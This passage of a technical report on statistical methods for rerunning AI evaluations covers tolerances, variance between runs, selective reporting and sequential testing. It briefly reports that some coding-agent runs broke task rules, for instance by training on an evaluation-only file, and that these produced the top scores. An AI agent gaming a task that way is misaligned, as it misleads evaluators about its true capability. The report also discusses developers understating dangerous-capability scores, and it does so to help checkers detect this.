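design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of questions from each source and ρ is the correlation between questions from the same source. All the tasks in SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, come from 12 code repositories. If 500 tasks were divided equally among the 12 and had a correlation of 0.05, the design effect would be about 3, and the 500 tasks would give as much information as about 165 unrelated ones. Like other shared difficulty, this correlation doesn't affect a rerun that uses the same tasks.

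### Giving some questions more attempts

The checker can attempt some questions more often than others. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluation, recommends Neyman allocation, which gives each question attempts in proportion to the standard deviation of its results. The checker first makes a few attempts at every question to estimate the standard deviations, then divides the remaining budget accordingly.

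Concentrating attempts on the uncertain questions can substantially reduce the standard error. Suppose that in the worked example the model always solves 4 questions, never solves 16, and has a 40% chance of solving each of the other 20. This fits the score of 30% and the within-question variance of 0.12. If the checker made all 200 attempts on the 20 uncertain questions, the standard error of the rerun score would fall from 2.4 to 1.7 points.

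The trial round can distort the score, however. If a model solves a question 10% of the time and the checker makes two trial attempts, both will fail 81% of the time. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the question gets no more attempts. If the checker makes eight more attempts whenever the first two differ, and scores the question by averaging all its attempts, the score will average about 4% instead of 10%. On a test of a dangerous capability, this would hide the rare successes.

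A checker can avoid the distortion by using the developer's results, instead of its own first attempts, to decide which questions get more attempts. Every question should still get a few. If the checker skipped the questions that the model never solved in the developer's run, it couldn't discover that the model can solve them.

In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) use a limited number of runs for a different purpose, to estimate the score a full evaluation would have given. In their main example, a full evaluation would run 880 coding tasks five times each, but the budget allows only 1,100 runs. They run every task once and a random 220 of them a second time, then use the number of disagreements between the paired runs to calculate the interval for the estimated score. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, this gave narrower intervals than picking 1,100 runs at random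 for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

They also prove that a single run per task can give exactly the right score and still not justify a narrow interval. If a model gives the same result every time, one run per task is enough to find its score. But the evaluator can't tell from one run per task whether the model's results vary, so the interval has to allow for the possibility that they do.

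The interval covers only the planned runs, so a checker can't use it directly to compare two independent evaluations. But the checker can estimate σ² with few extra runs by repeating a random quarter of the questions and halving the share whose two results differ. With 220 repeated tasks and a true σ² of 0.12, the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.014. In a 40-question test, a quarter is only 10 questions, of which two or three would be expected to differ, so the checker should repeat every question in a small test.

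### How much agents' scores vary

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) report the most extensive measurements of agents in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested three open models on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Each model ran with two scaffolds, the programs that give it tools and carry out its commands, and at two temperatures, one of them zero. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every task, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

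Within each combination, the highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

| Model and scaffold | Usual temperature: average score ± standard deviation | Temperature zero: average score ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
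| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the variation in any of the six pairs. With only ten runs each, the standard deviations are too uncertain to show that it increased the variation. Temperature zero lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points with one scaffold and 15 with the other, so a checker who chose it to get a steadier result would have measured a much weaker agent.

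Bjarnason and colleagues also looked for where two runs of the same task first differed. For DeepSWE-preview with the nano-agent scaffold, the median was the fifth token at the usual temperature and the 56th at temperature zero. In one temperature-zero example, two runs of Qwen3-32B were identical for 93 tokens. One then searched a single file for the code it had to change, while the other searched the whole directory. The first put its change in the wrong place and failed, and the second succeeded.

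Their formula for the number of runs is

runs per side = 2 × (2.80 × SD / δ)²

where SD is the standard deviation between runs. With the median of 1.5 points, it takes 9 runs on each side to detect a two-point difference and 36 to detect a one-point difference. With the largest standard deviation they observed, the figures are 13 and 51.

Bjarnason and colleagues meant the formula for comparing different agents, but it matches the rerun formula because SD² is σ²/n. It treats the 500 tasks as fixed, which is right for a rerun. If a developer publishes a single run with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the smallest gap that a rerun could detect with 80% power, however many runs it includes, is 2.80 × 1.5, or 4.2 points.

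A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks implies an average within-question variance of about 0.11, close to the 0.12 in the worked example. With the same variance, single runs of a 40-question test would have a standard deviation of 5.3 points. The published measurements therefore understate how much an agent's score would vary on a typical test of dangerous capabilities.

The formula also assumes the standard deviation is known. According to Bjarnason and colleagues' table, one run per side can be enough to detect a 10-point difference, but a checker with one run can't tell whether the usual standard deviation applies.

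When a test consists of a single long task, precision can come only from repeating it. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave coding agents one such task, improving a program that predicts which flights will leave late. They ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times and scored each improved program by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one.

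Among runs that followed the rules, the median standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 difference between the best and worst pairings' averages. When three runs of one agent were compared with three runs of another on the same model, the weaker agent scored higher 28% to 44% of the time. The paper estimates that telling two agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model. These numbers are based on the largest differences it happened to observe, and the paper recommends planning instead for the smallest difference that would change a decision.

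With three runs on each side of such a task, the rerun formula gives a minimum detectable change in AUC of 0.024, more than twice the difference between the best and worst pairings. A developer's score based on three attempts at one task is therefore very hard to check.

Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, for example by training on a file meant only for evaluation, and these ten included the seven highest scores. Counting them raises the median standard deviation from 0.0107 to 0.0133, so the same precision would require about 55% more runs. The developer and the checker need to agree beforehand on which runs to exclude, since a single such run can noticeably change the average of three runs.

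Some evaluators use a rule of thumb instead of the formula. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which proposes a way to profile models for particular uses, reports a difference only if it exceeds the gap between the highest and lowest scores in the repeated runs. Caution is reasonable, since one estimated effect changed from +23.3 points to −9.3 between supposedly identical repetitions. But with five runs per side, the rule has 80% power only for differences of about 5.8 standard deviations, compared with 1.8 for the formula. The rule also becomes less sensitive with more runs, because the gap tends to grow. The paper acknowledges both points. If applied to a rerun, the rule would make agreement very easy to achieve, and a checker who did more runs would be even less likely to find a disagreement.

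### When a score appears to have settled

Each new run moves the average less, even when the average is still far from the true rate. An evaluator who keeps running the test until the average stops moving, instead of choosing a number of runs from a formula, may therefore stop too early. In the worked example, the averages after four and five passes through the questions will typically differ by only 1.2 points, but the five-pass average still has a standard error of 2.4 points.

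Studies of stability can make the same mistake. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) describe SimpleAudit, which uses one AI model to question another and a third to grade the conversation for safety from 0 to 100. They ran each combination of models ten times on eight Norwegian scenarios, then compared averages of fewer runs with the average of all ten. For models with their safety training intact, a single run was typically 8.3 points from the ten-run average, and an average of nine runs was 0.9 points from it. They conclude that scores stabilize to within about one point by ten runs.

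But those nine runs are also nine of the ten in the reference average, so the two averages have to be close. When k runs come from a set of N, the typical distance between their averages is proportional to

√(1/k − 1/N)

The typical distance between the average of k runs and the average of all ten is proportional to √(1/k − 1/10). This is 0.949 for one run and 0.105 for nine, so the distance should shrink by a factor of 9, however noisy the scores are. Dividing the one-run distance of 8.3 points by 9 gives 0.9, which matches the reported value. A ten-run average is typically farther from the average over endless runs, by about 2.8 points.

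Their main comparisons still look sound. They used 36 scenarios for these instead of eight, and the two standard deviations they report for them are 4.4 and 5.0 points. If the other models varied about as much, the difference between two ten-run averages would have a standard error of about 2.1 points. The differences they emphasize, between two model families at three sizes, range from 6.0 to 14.2 points.

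*Don't Measure Once* (2026), a study of how often AI search tools mention particular brands, compares averages over fewer runs with a ten-run average. It warns that the error at nine runs is too small because those nine runs are also part of the ten-run average.

Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, found a more extreme version of the problem in his own work. He had asked models to list the rules, conditions and other parts of a prompt, and wanted to know how many runs it took for the number of parts to settle. He counted a case as settled once its running average stayed close to the average of all its runs. The two averages are always equal at the last run, so every case counted as settled by then. Each case had two to five runs, and 48 of the 98 met the criterion only at the last one.

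He also found that the documentation and the code defined "close" differently. The documentation described a tolerance of 5% of the average, while the code used an absolute difference of 0.05 parts. Of the 98 cases, 80 settled before the last run under the documented definition, but only 50 did under the one in the code. Sarkar concludes that his study can't show that any fixed number of reruns is enough. He also couldn't simply repeat it with more runs, because the provider had withdrawn four of the eight models in his main comparison within ten weeks.

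A valid test of stability compares the average of the first k runs with the average of a separate set of runs. In the worked example, the difference between two separate five-pass averages has a standard error of 3.5 points, the same as the difference between the developer's run and the checker's.

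## Setting the tolerance when two test set-ups are never identical

The sample-size formulas assume that the true gap is zero when the model is unchanged. But the developer and the checker use different servers, software versions, graders and time limits, and each difference can shift the model's true success rate a little. Suppose these differences add up to a true gap of one point in the worked example. With 1,000 attempts per question on each side, the difference test flags that gap 98% of the time, and with unlimited attempts it would flag almost every honest rerun as a disagreement.

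Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found a similar problem in simulations. When a 95% interval leaves out the effect of choosing a particular prompt or grader, it contains the true value less and less often as the number of questions grows, because more questions narrow the interval without reducing the error from those choices.

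A tolerance solves this problem, but the two sides need a reason to choose 5 points instead of 15.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

Laboratories that measure physical quantities have the same difficulty, and measurement scientists have two words for it. *Repeatability* is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a measurement with the same method and equipment within a short time. *Reproducibility* is how closely they agree when different laboratories use the same method with their own staff and equipment. ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, relates the two:

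s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

Here s_r is the standard deviation of results within one laboratory, s_L is the standard deviation due to differences between laboratories, and s_R combines the two. For a test with fixed questions, s_r is the standard error from sampling noise, which is 2.4 points in the worked example. Running more attempts reduces s_r but not s_L.

The standard's reproducibility limit is the gap that two laboratories' results should exceed only 5% of the time:

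R = 1.96 × √2 × s_R ≈ 2.77 × s_R

(The similar figure of 2.80 in the sample-size formula is 1.96 + 0.84, and the resemblance is a coincidence.)

Suppose six organizations each run the 40-question test with five attempts per question, and their scores have a standard deviation of 3.87 points. Removing the sampling noise leaves s_L = √(3.87² − 2.45²), or 3.0 points. The reproducibility limit is then 10.7 points, so a gap of 8 points between two organizations is within the expected range. For two runs in one organization, the limit uses s_r and is only 6.8 points, the same as the prediction interval's cut-off.

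ISO 13528, a standard for exercises in which many laboratories measure the same sample, includes a criterion that lets each side state its own uncertainty:

E_n = (x − X) / √(U_x² + U_X²)

Here x is a laboratory's result, X is the reference value, and each U is an expanded uncertainty, usually two standard errors. The result is satisfactory if E_n lies between −1 and +1. If both uncertainties in the worked example include only sampling noise, each U is 4.9 points and E_n is 8/6.9, or 1.15, which is unsatisfactory. If they also include the 3 points of variation between organizations, each U rises to 7.7 points and E_n falls to 0.73.

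Both criteria judge the observed gap, so they share the difference test's weakness that a noisy run passes easily. With E_n, a developer can even pass by claiming a larger uncertainty. An equivalence test already allows for sampling noise, so its tolerance should cover only the part that more attempts can't remove:

tolerance = 2.77 × s_L = 2.77 × 3.0 ≈ 8.3 points

A checker who used the full 10.7 points as the tolerance would count the sampling noise twice.

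### How much set-ups change scores

The 3-point figure is invented. Published measurements range from almost nothing to 76 points, a spread in accuracy across prompt formats that Messing cites from earlier work. Scoring can also have a large effect. Singh changed only the rule that picks the final answer out of a model's text on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the score rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same outputs. A strict rule might accept only a number after a particular marker, while a lenient one takes the last number in the text. This result came from one small model in an exploratory study, and Singh treats it as a configuration defect. Either side can easily check for such a difference by scoring the other's saved outputs with its own rule.

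When an AI model does the grading, the choice of grader can matter more than the choice of questions. Messing had three models judge 141 responses from a safety test. Differences between the judges, including their disagreements over particular responses and prompts, accounted for 73% of the variance in the result, while prompt wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%. In Messing's safety and political-ideology examples, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

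Those corrected figures include uncertainty about how other judges would have graded. If the developer and the checker use the same judge with the same instructions, its leniency affects both scores and largely cancels in the gap between them, as question difficulty does. If the checker uses a different judge, the difference in leniency becomes part of the gap.

Scores on agent tests also depend on the machine. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, under six sets of resource limits with the same model, tasks and agent software. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than when the system stopped any task that exceeded its recommended resources.

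Raising resources to about three times the recommended level mainly prevented crashes, which fell from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%. The score hardly changed, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the agent could use approaches that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages, and the score rose by almost 4 points. On SWE-bench, which needs less memory, giving the agent five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each.

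The scaffold, the software that runs the agent, usually affects scores more than the prompt or temperature does. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking. On GPQA Diamond, which needs no scaffold, one model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80% across different prompts and temperatures. Epoch saw similar variation with the settings unchanged, so that range is weak evidence that the settings had any effect.

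Epoch also ran open models through different hosting companies. Some hosts cut responses short or refused requests when busy, and Epoch's experiment counted the resulting errors as wrong answers. In one case, the requested level of reasoning effort got lost between the routing service Epoch used and the host, so the model performed the same at all three levels. A checker who didn't look at the transcripts could easily mistake faults like these for a weaker model.

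### Is a different result the next day a set-up effect?

*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) sent a model 100 requests to rank ten candidate solutions, then sent exactly the same requests again at least 24 hours later. Only 78 of the 100 rankings were the same the second time, although all the information the provider returned about the model was unchanged.

A follow-up experiment ruled out an overnight change in the service, which had looked like the cause. Zhu and Zhang repeated the 100 requests five times on each of two days. Typical agreement was 80.5% between runs on the same day and 80.0% between runs on different days. In a second round over five days, the figures were 81.5% and 81.0%. In ISO 5725 terms, almost all of the variation was poor repeatability, which can be reduced by averaging over more attempts. A checker who had widened the tolerance to allow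 for changes between days would have been allowing for noise that also occurs between runs on the same day.

The 78% figure also overstates the instability. A full ranking of ten candidates counts as different if any two neighbours swap places, and many of these candidates were nearly tied. The top choice was the same in 95 of the 100 requests, and about 98.6% of pairs kept their order.

Other set-ups are much steadier. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, ran open models themselves instead of using a shared service. When they repeated part of a multiple-choice test on the same kind of graphics processor, the parsed answers and marks were the same on all 799 questions. With another model on a different processor, 58% of the token sequences changed but the study's verdicts did not.

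Zhu and Zhang's test of a self-hosted model suggests why shared services are less steady. The model's rankings agreed 98.7% of the time on a quiet server but only 89.3% when the server was handling eight other streams of requests. A checker should therefore measure repeatability under the same conditions as the rerun. These figures leave out malformed replies and come from one model on one server, so they don't prove that load causes the variation on commercial services.

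### Two precedents for fixing a limit

Drug regulators have long set tolerances for products that are supposed to be the same. A company that wants to sell a generic drug usually gives volunteers both the generic and the original, then compares how much of each reaches the bloodstream. Under the usual criterion, described in the US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2001), the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two averages must lie entirely between 80% and 125%.

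The limits of 80% and 125% are equally far from 100% on a logarithmic scale, because 1/0.80 is 1.25, so the test gives the same answer whichever drug is in the numerator. If a generic delivers 94% as much of the drug as the original, with a confidence interval from 86% to 103%, it passes. With fewer volunteers, the interval might run from 78% to 113%, and the generic would fail because 78% is below the lower limit. This is the equivalence test from the earlier section, applied to a ratio.

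FDA says the 80–125% limits generally rest on "a clinical judgment" that products outside them should be denied market access. The limits therefore started as a judgement about consequences and have become a convention. Companies know them before running a trial and can't negotiate wider ones after an unfavourable result.

The same guidance offered two other methods that could widen the limit for drugs whose effects vary a lot. These compare the difference between the generic and the original with the difference between two doses of the original, since nobody can expect a generic to match the original better than the original matches itself. A checker could similarly compare the gap between its score and the developer's with the variation among the developer's own runs on different machines.

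The drawback is that a more variable product gets a wider limit. FDA partly guarded against this by also requiring the observed ratio to lie within 80–125%. An AI version would need a similar cap, or a developer with careless procedures would be allowed a larger error than a careful one. FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026) replaced the 2001 guidance in May 2026. It includes methods for highly variable drugs and for those where small differences in dose matter, so even in this field a single tolerance doesn't suit every product.

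In MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware, companies measure how long their systems take to train a standard model to a target accuracy. A company could make its hardware look faster than it is by changing the training method so that the model needs fewer passes through the data. MLPerf's rules therefore require submissions to use a method equivalent to a published reference version.

A further check compares how quickly each submission learns with how quickly the reference learns. According to Dell Technologies, a participant in the tests, the check is meant to catch submissions that need fewer passes than the reference. It has only a lower limit, because learning more slowly gives a company no advantage. The number of runs varies by test, from 3 for a large language model to 40 for medical image segmentation. MLCommons, the organization behind MLPerf, has estimated the remaining variation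 in results at very roughly ±2.5% for image tests and ±5% for the others.

MLPerf matches the test set-ups first and uses statistics only to judge the differences that remain. It also gives the most scrutiny to discrepancies that would benefit the submitter. For a dangerous capability, the equivalent is a rerun score above the reported one, because a lower reported score makes the model look safer.

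### Three ways to choose the number

A tolerance can be based on measured variation between laboratories, the size of gap that would change a decision, or a convention. The table applies each to the worked example, assuming a score of 45% would trigger stronger safeguards.

| Basis | Tolerance for a reported 30% | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Measured variation, s_L = 3 points | 8.3 points either way | Needs many laboratories, and rewards careless ones |
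| Gap that would change the decision | 15 points upwards | Accepts large errors far from the threshold |
| Convention, 80–125% of the reported score | 6 points down, 7.5 up | Has no connection with this test |

Measured variation is arguably the fairest basis for the tolerance, since honest laboratories would seldom fail for reasons they couldn't avoid. But a handful of laboratories is too few to measure it well. With the six organizations in the example, the 95% interval for s_R runs from 2.4 to 9.5 points, so the calculated tolerance could be anything from zero to 25 points. Past practice is also a poor guide to what is acceptable. If six organizations differed mainly because two of them used a faulty grader, a tolerance based on their variation would be large enough to hide the fault.

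A decision-based tolerance at least has a rationale, but here it would count a true score of 44% as agreeing with a reported 30%. It works better as an upper limit on the tolerance than as the tolerance itself.

Conventions are valuable in drug regulation in large part because they stop the parties from arguing over each case, but the 80–125% rule would be a bad one to copy for AI tests. For a reported score of 4%, it allows a rise of one point, which few tests could measure. For a reported 90%, it allows a fall to 72% and sets no effective upper limit, since no score can exceed 100%. A convention for AI tests would have to be in percentage points or odds, and it would lack the decades of experience that support the drug rule.

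It is probably best to use the first two approaches together. The tolerance should be large enough for honest laboratories to meet, given the measured variation, but no larger than the decision allows. In the example, those limits are 8.3 and 15 points, and the tolerance should be near the lower one. If the threshold were 35% instead of 45%, the decision would allow only 5 points. No tolerance would then satisfy both limits, and the two sides would have to make their set-ups more alike before a rerun could show whether the scores agree.

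They can calculate how any tolerance will perform before committing to it. The next table shows how often an honest developer would pass the equivalence test. In the columns for different set-ups, each side's set-up shifts its true score at random with a standard deviation of 3 points.

| Tolerance | Same set-up, 5 attempts per question | Different set-ups, 5 attempts | Same set-up, 20 attempts | Different set-ups, 20 attempts |
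|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3 points | 55% | 37% | over 99% | 77% |
| 10 points | 79% | 57% | over 99.9% | 88% |
| 15 points | 99% | 91% | over 99.9% | 99% |

Zhu and Zhang did not start with such a calculation. They required 99% of their rankings to match the next day before measuring how repeatable the rankings were, and no service they tested could have met that limit. They discovered this after 52,988 requests, through a pilot that cost 3 yuan. They now recommend running a small pilot, then a simulation, and fixing the limit only if a sound set-up would pass at least 90% of the time and a faulty one at most 10%. With five attempts per question and different set-ups, 15 points is the only tolerance in the table that meets this standard.

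### Does a wide tolerance excuse misreporting?

A developer who knows the tolerance can misreport a score by almost that much and may still pass the check. Suppose the true rate in the worked example is 37%, the developer deliberately reports 30%, and both sides' data amount to 20 attempts per question. The equivalence test would confirm the report 53% of the time with a tolerance of 10 points, and more than 99% of the time with a tolerance of 15 points. The developer can also attribute any gap the checker finds to differences between the set-ups.

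Fixing the tolerance beforehand stops the developer from widening it to fit an embarrassing result, but it doesn't stop anyone from misreporting a score by less than the tolerance. The checker should therefore publish the gap and its interval even when the score passes. In this example, a difference test would detect the 7-point gap about 98% of the time, so the verdict would usually be "different but within tolerance" or "different", and readers would know there was something to explain.

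Set-up differences also can't explain every gap, because many of them shift scores in a known direction. In Anthropic's experiments, tighter resource limits lowered scores. If the checker in the worked example had less memory than the developer, the rerun should have scored lower than the reported result, not 8 points higher. The tolerance should therefore include an allowance for less memory only when the rerun score is below the reported one.

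A stronger remedy is to remove the known differences between the set-ups. The developer and the checker can use the same prompts, scaffold, answer-extraction rule, grader and resource limits, and agree on how to treat errors and time-outs. Where they can't match something, the checker can run the test both ways and measure the effect. If the scores differ by 8 points and the developer's memory limits account for 5, only the other 3 need to be compared with the tolerance, although the 5-point estimate has its own sampling noise.

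Anthropic recommends setting resource limits within a range where the scores at both ends are within noise of each other. On Terminal-Bench, it considers up to three times the recommended resources acceptable because the scores didn't differ significantly (p = 0.40). Like the difference test, this treats a nonsignificant difference as agreement. An equivalence test between the two ends of the range would be a better basis for choosing the range.

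Matching has limits too. Checkers can't see how a commercial provider runs its servers, and the provider's version labels aren't a reliable substitute. One provider that Zhu and Zhang tested attached the same detailed version label to every response, yet full rankings still agreed only 88% of the time. Closer matching also requires a smaller tolerance, and confirming agreement within it takes more data. If closer matching reduced s_L from 3 points to 1, the tolerance would fall to 2.8 points. Even if the true gap were zero, confirming agreement with 80% power would then take about 67 attempts per question on each side.

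The most serious objection to matching is that a checker who copies the developer's set-up also copies its mistakes. Xu and Chen began their work after an apparent improvement in a model held up on fresh questions. An audit then found that the test software, which the repeat had also used, had been sending the model the correct answers. When Xu and Chen deliberately introduced six kinds of defect, repeating the test through the same software reproduced the distorted result in 9 of the 20 cases they could evaluate.

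There is a case for two reruns. One uses the developer's set-up and a small tolerance to check whether the developer reported what its own procedure produces. The other uses the checker's set-up and a larger tolerance to check whether the result depends on the developer's procedure.

*Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (Joshi, 2026) reran an evaluation based on a chess variant in which a player must guess which of the opponent's pieces is secretly the king. An earlier study had found that one model's stated probabilities were worse than treating every piece as equally likely. Joshi found the same weakness with the original set-up, with a squared error 0.053 higher than that of the equal-probability guess. With a rebuilt set-up, using the same model name on the same day, this excess was 0.043 lower (95% interval 0.018 to 0.067). Six parts of the set-up changed together, so the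 experiment can't show which one was responsible. But a single rerun with the rebuilt set-up would have made the earlier study look wrong, even though it had accurately reported the result of its own set-up.

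## Judging many reruns, selected scores and follow-up samples

The error rates in the previous sections hold when the checker tests one reported score, the developer didn't pick the run for its result, and the checker fixed the number of attempts beforehand. In practice, a checker may rerun dozens of evaluations from one system card, the developer may have published the best of several runs, and either side may collect more data after seeing the first results. A statistical test that is sound for a single planned rerun can be badly misleading in these cases.

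### False alarms among many reruns

A difference test at the 5% level wrongly flags one honest score in twenty. If a checker reruns 20 tests with independent noise and every reported score is honest, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The Holm correction brings this chance down to 5% or less. The checker sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. Only the scores before that point count as disagreements.

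The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict. If the tests are independent, it keeps the false-discovery rate, the average share of flagged scores that are false alarms, at or below 5%. The checker sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position i with 0.05 × i/m. The checker then finds the last p-value at or below its limit and flags that score and every score earlier in the order.

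The table applies both to 20 invented reruns, with the worked example in fifth place. The other 14 p-values are above 0.05.

| Position | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 |
| 5 (worked example) | 0.021 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 |
| 6 | 0.040 | 0.0033 | 0.0150 |

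The checker would flag six scores without a correction, four with Benjamini-Hochberg and one with Holm. The eight-point gap counts as a disagreement when tested alone, but not when tested as one of these 20.

This correction helps the developer, who could exploit it by publishing many scores that are easy to reproduce, making any single score harder to challenge. With a p-value limit of 0.0025, the smallest detectable gap in the worked example rises from 9.7 to 13.4 points. The checker can limit this effect by naming, before the reruns, the few scores that the safety conclusion depends on, and correcting only within that group. In a group of two, the Holm limit for the smaller p-value is 0.025, so the eight-point gap would still be significant if its p-value were the smaller one. For the remaining scores, Benjamini-Hochberg is a reasonable way to choose which gaps to investigate.

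Equivalence tests have the opposite problem. To claim that all 20 scores agree, the checker needs each one to pass at the usual 5% level. No correction for multiple tests is necessary, because a single score beyond the tolerance makes the claim false. But honest developers will rarely pass all 20 tests. With five attempts per question and a tolerance of 10 points, an unchanged model passes one test 79% of the time and all 20 less than 1% of the time. An 80% chance of passing all 20 would take about 11 attempts per question in both the original run and the rerun.

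### Small gaps in the same direction

Many reruns together can also reveal a bias that a single rerun would usually miss. Suppose a developer's scores are all 3 points too favourable and each comparison has the worked example's standard error of 3.5 points. The difference test flags any one comparison only 14% of the time. The average of 20 independent gaps has a standard error of 3.5/√20, or 0.8 points, and a test on that average detects the bias 97% of the time. The checker has to give each gap a plus or minus sign according to whether it favours the developer, and whether a higher score is favourable depends on the kind of test.

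Epoch AI's comparison of science scores found no significant difference for any model, but six of the seven scores that developers had reported themselves were higher than Epoch's. A sign test gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven. Seven tosses have 128 possible outcomes, and 16 of them split at least six to one in either direction, so the two-sided p-value is 16/128, or 0.125. All seven scores would have had to be higher for the p-value to fall below 0.05.

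The sign test ignores the sizes of the gaps, and tests that use them give different results. The seven reported scores exceed the reruns by 1.1 points on average. A test using Epoch's standard errors, which are probably too large for this purpose, gives a p-value of 0.26 for that average. A t-test, which estimates the noise from the spread of the seven gaps, gives 0.02. Adding the eighth model, Mistral's, raises the t-test's p-value to 0.29. That model's score came from an outside evaluator, which is a good reason to exclude it, but anyone who makes this choice after seeing the table can pick the result they want. The p-value of 0.02 is weak evidence on its own, but it is a reason to collect more comparisons.

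Even a clear pattern wouldn't show which side caused it. If the checker's software lost some answers to time-outs, its scores would be too low on every test, and pooling the results would make it look as if developers consistently exaggerated their scores.

### When the reported score is the best of several runs

A developer that runs a test five times and publishes the highest score reports a real result, but one that is too high on average. If the noise is normally distributed, the expected excess is a multiple of the standard deviation between runs:

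| Runs to choose from | Expected excess in standard deviations | If runs vary by 1.5 points | If runs vary by 5.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 points | 3.1 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 points | 6.4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 points | 8.4 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.8 points | 10.2 points |

The 1.5 points are the median Bjarnason and colleagues measured for coding agents on 500 tasks, and the 5.5 points apply to a single pass through the worked example's 40 questions.

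If the reported score is the best of five runs, an honest rerun should score about 1.7 points lower on average on the 500-task test. A checker who assumed both scores came from ordinary single runs would flag about 9% of honest reruns instead of 5%. A checker who mistook the published maximum for an average of five runs, and compared it with the average of five new runs, would flag about 45%.

On a test of a dangerous capability, a developer who wants to look safe would choose the lowest score, so an honest rerun should score higher. Suppose the worked example's 30% were the lowest of five single passes. It would be 6.4 points too low on average, so the checker should expect about 36.4%, and the observed 38% would not be surprising.

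The checker can make this adjustment only if the developer discloses enough about its runs. If the developer publishes all five scores, the checker can use their average, which has no selection bias. If it publishes only the chosen score, the checker needs to know the selection rule and the number of runs, and can estimate the standard deviation from the rerun. Without the number of runs, the checker can't tell an excess of 0.8 points from one of 2.8. Pooling results across tests can still expose selective reporting. If a developer reported the best of five runs on each of 20 tests like the 500-task one and the checker ran each test once, the average gap would be about −1.7 points with a standard error of 0.4. Reruns can't reveal a test whose results the developer left out altogether.

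Choosing among different set-ups is harder to correct for, because some of the top set-up's lead is real. Suppose a developer tries five prompts whose true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, and each run adds noise of 1.5 points. The top-scoring prompt will score about 2.9 points above the average of the five. About 1.9 of those points are real and 1.0 is luck, so a rerun with the same prompt should score about a point lower.

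To avoid such effects, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to choose prompts and settings on one set of questions and report results from another, typically 20–30% of the total. It adds that the absolute size of the sets matters more than the percentages. A 40-question test would leave 8 to 12 questions for the reported results. With 10 questions and five attempts on each side, the smallest detectable gap is about 19 points. A developer with a small test can instead choose the set-up, run all the questions again, and publish only the new run. The prompt may still suit those questions unusually well, but the checker's run will have the same advantage.

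Some scores are designed to count only the best of several attempts. *Pass@5* is the share of questions that the model solves at least once in five attempts. If the model in the worked example always solved 4 questions, never solved 16, and had a 40% chance of solving each of the other 20 on any attempt, its average score would be 30% but its pass@5 would be 56%. Either figure is legitimate, as long as the checker calculates the same one.

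### Looking at the results during the rerun

A checker who gets an unclear result will want to make more attempts, but each extra look at the data raises the chance that noise alone will cross the cut-off. If the checker tests the gap after each of five equal batches, using 1.96 standard errors every time and stopping at the first significant result, the false-alarm rate is 14%. It rises to 19% with 10 looks and 25% with 20. The same problem arises when a developer keeps running a test until the upper bound falls below a danger threshold. If the true rate is exactly at the threshold, the chance of wrongly concluding that it is lower rises from 5% with one look to about 13% with five.

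*Group-sequential limits* allow a planned number of looks at the data and raise the cut-offs to compensate. For five looks, the Pocock limits require 2.41 standard errors at each look. The O'Brien-Fleming limits start at 4.56 and fall to 2.04 by the last look, so stopping early takes very strong evidence, but the final test is almost as sensitive as if it were the only one.

An *always-valid interval* needs no planned number of looks. One version uses the Bayes factor from the section on small tests. If there is no gap, the chance that the Bayes factor ever reaches 20 in favour of one is at most 1 in 20, however often the checker looks. The corresponding interval is

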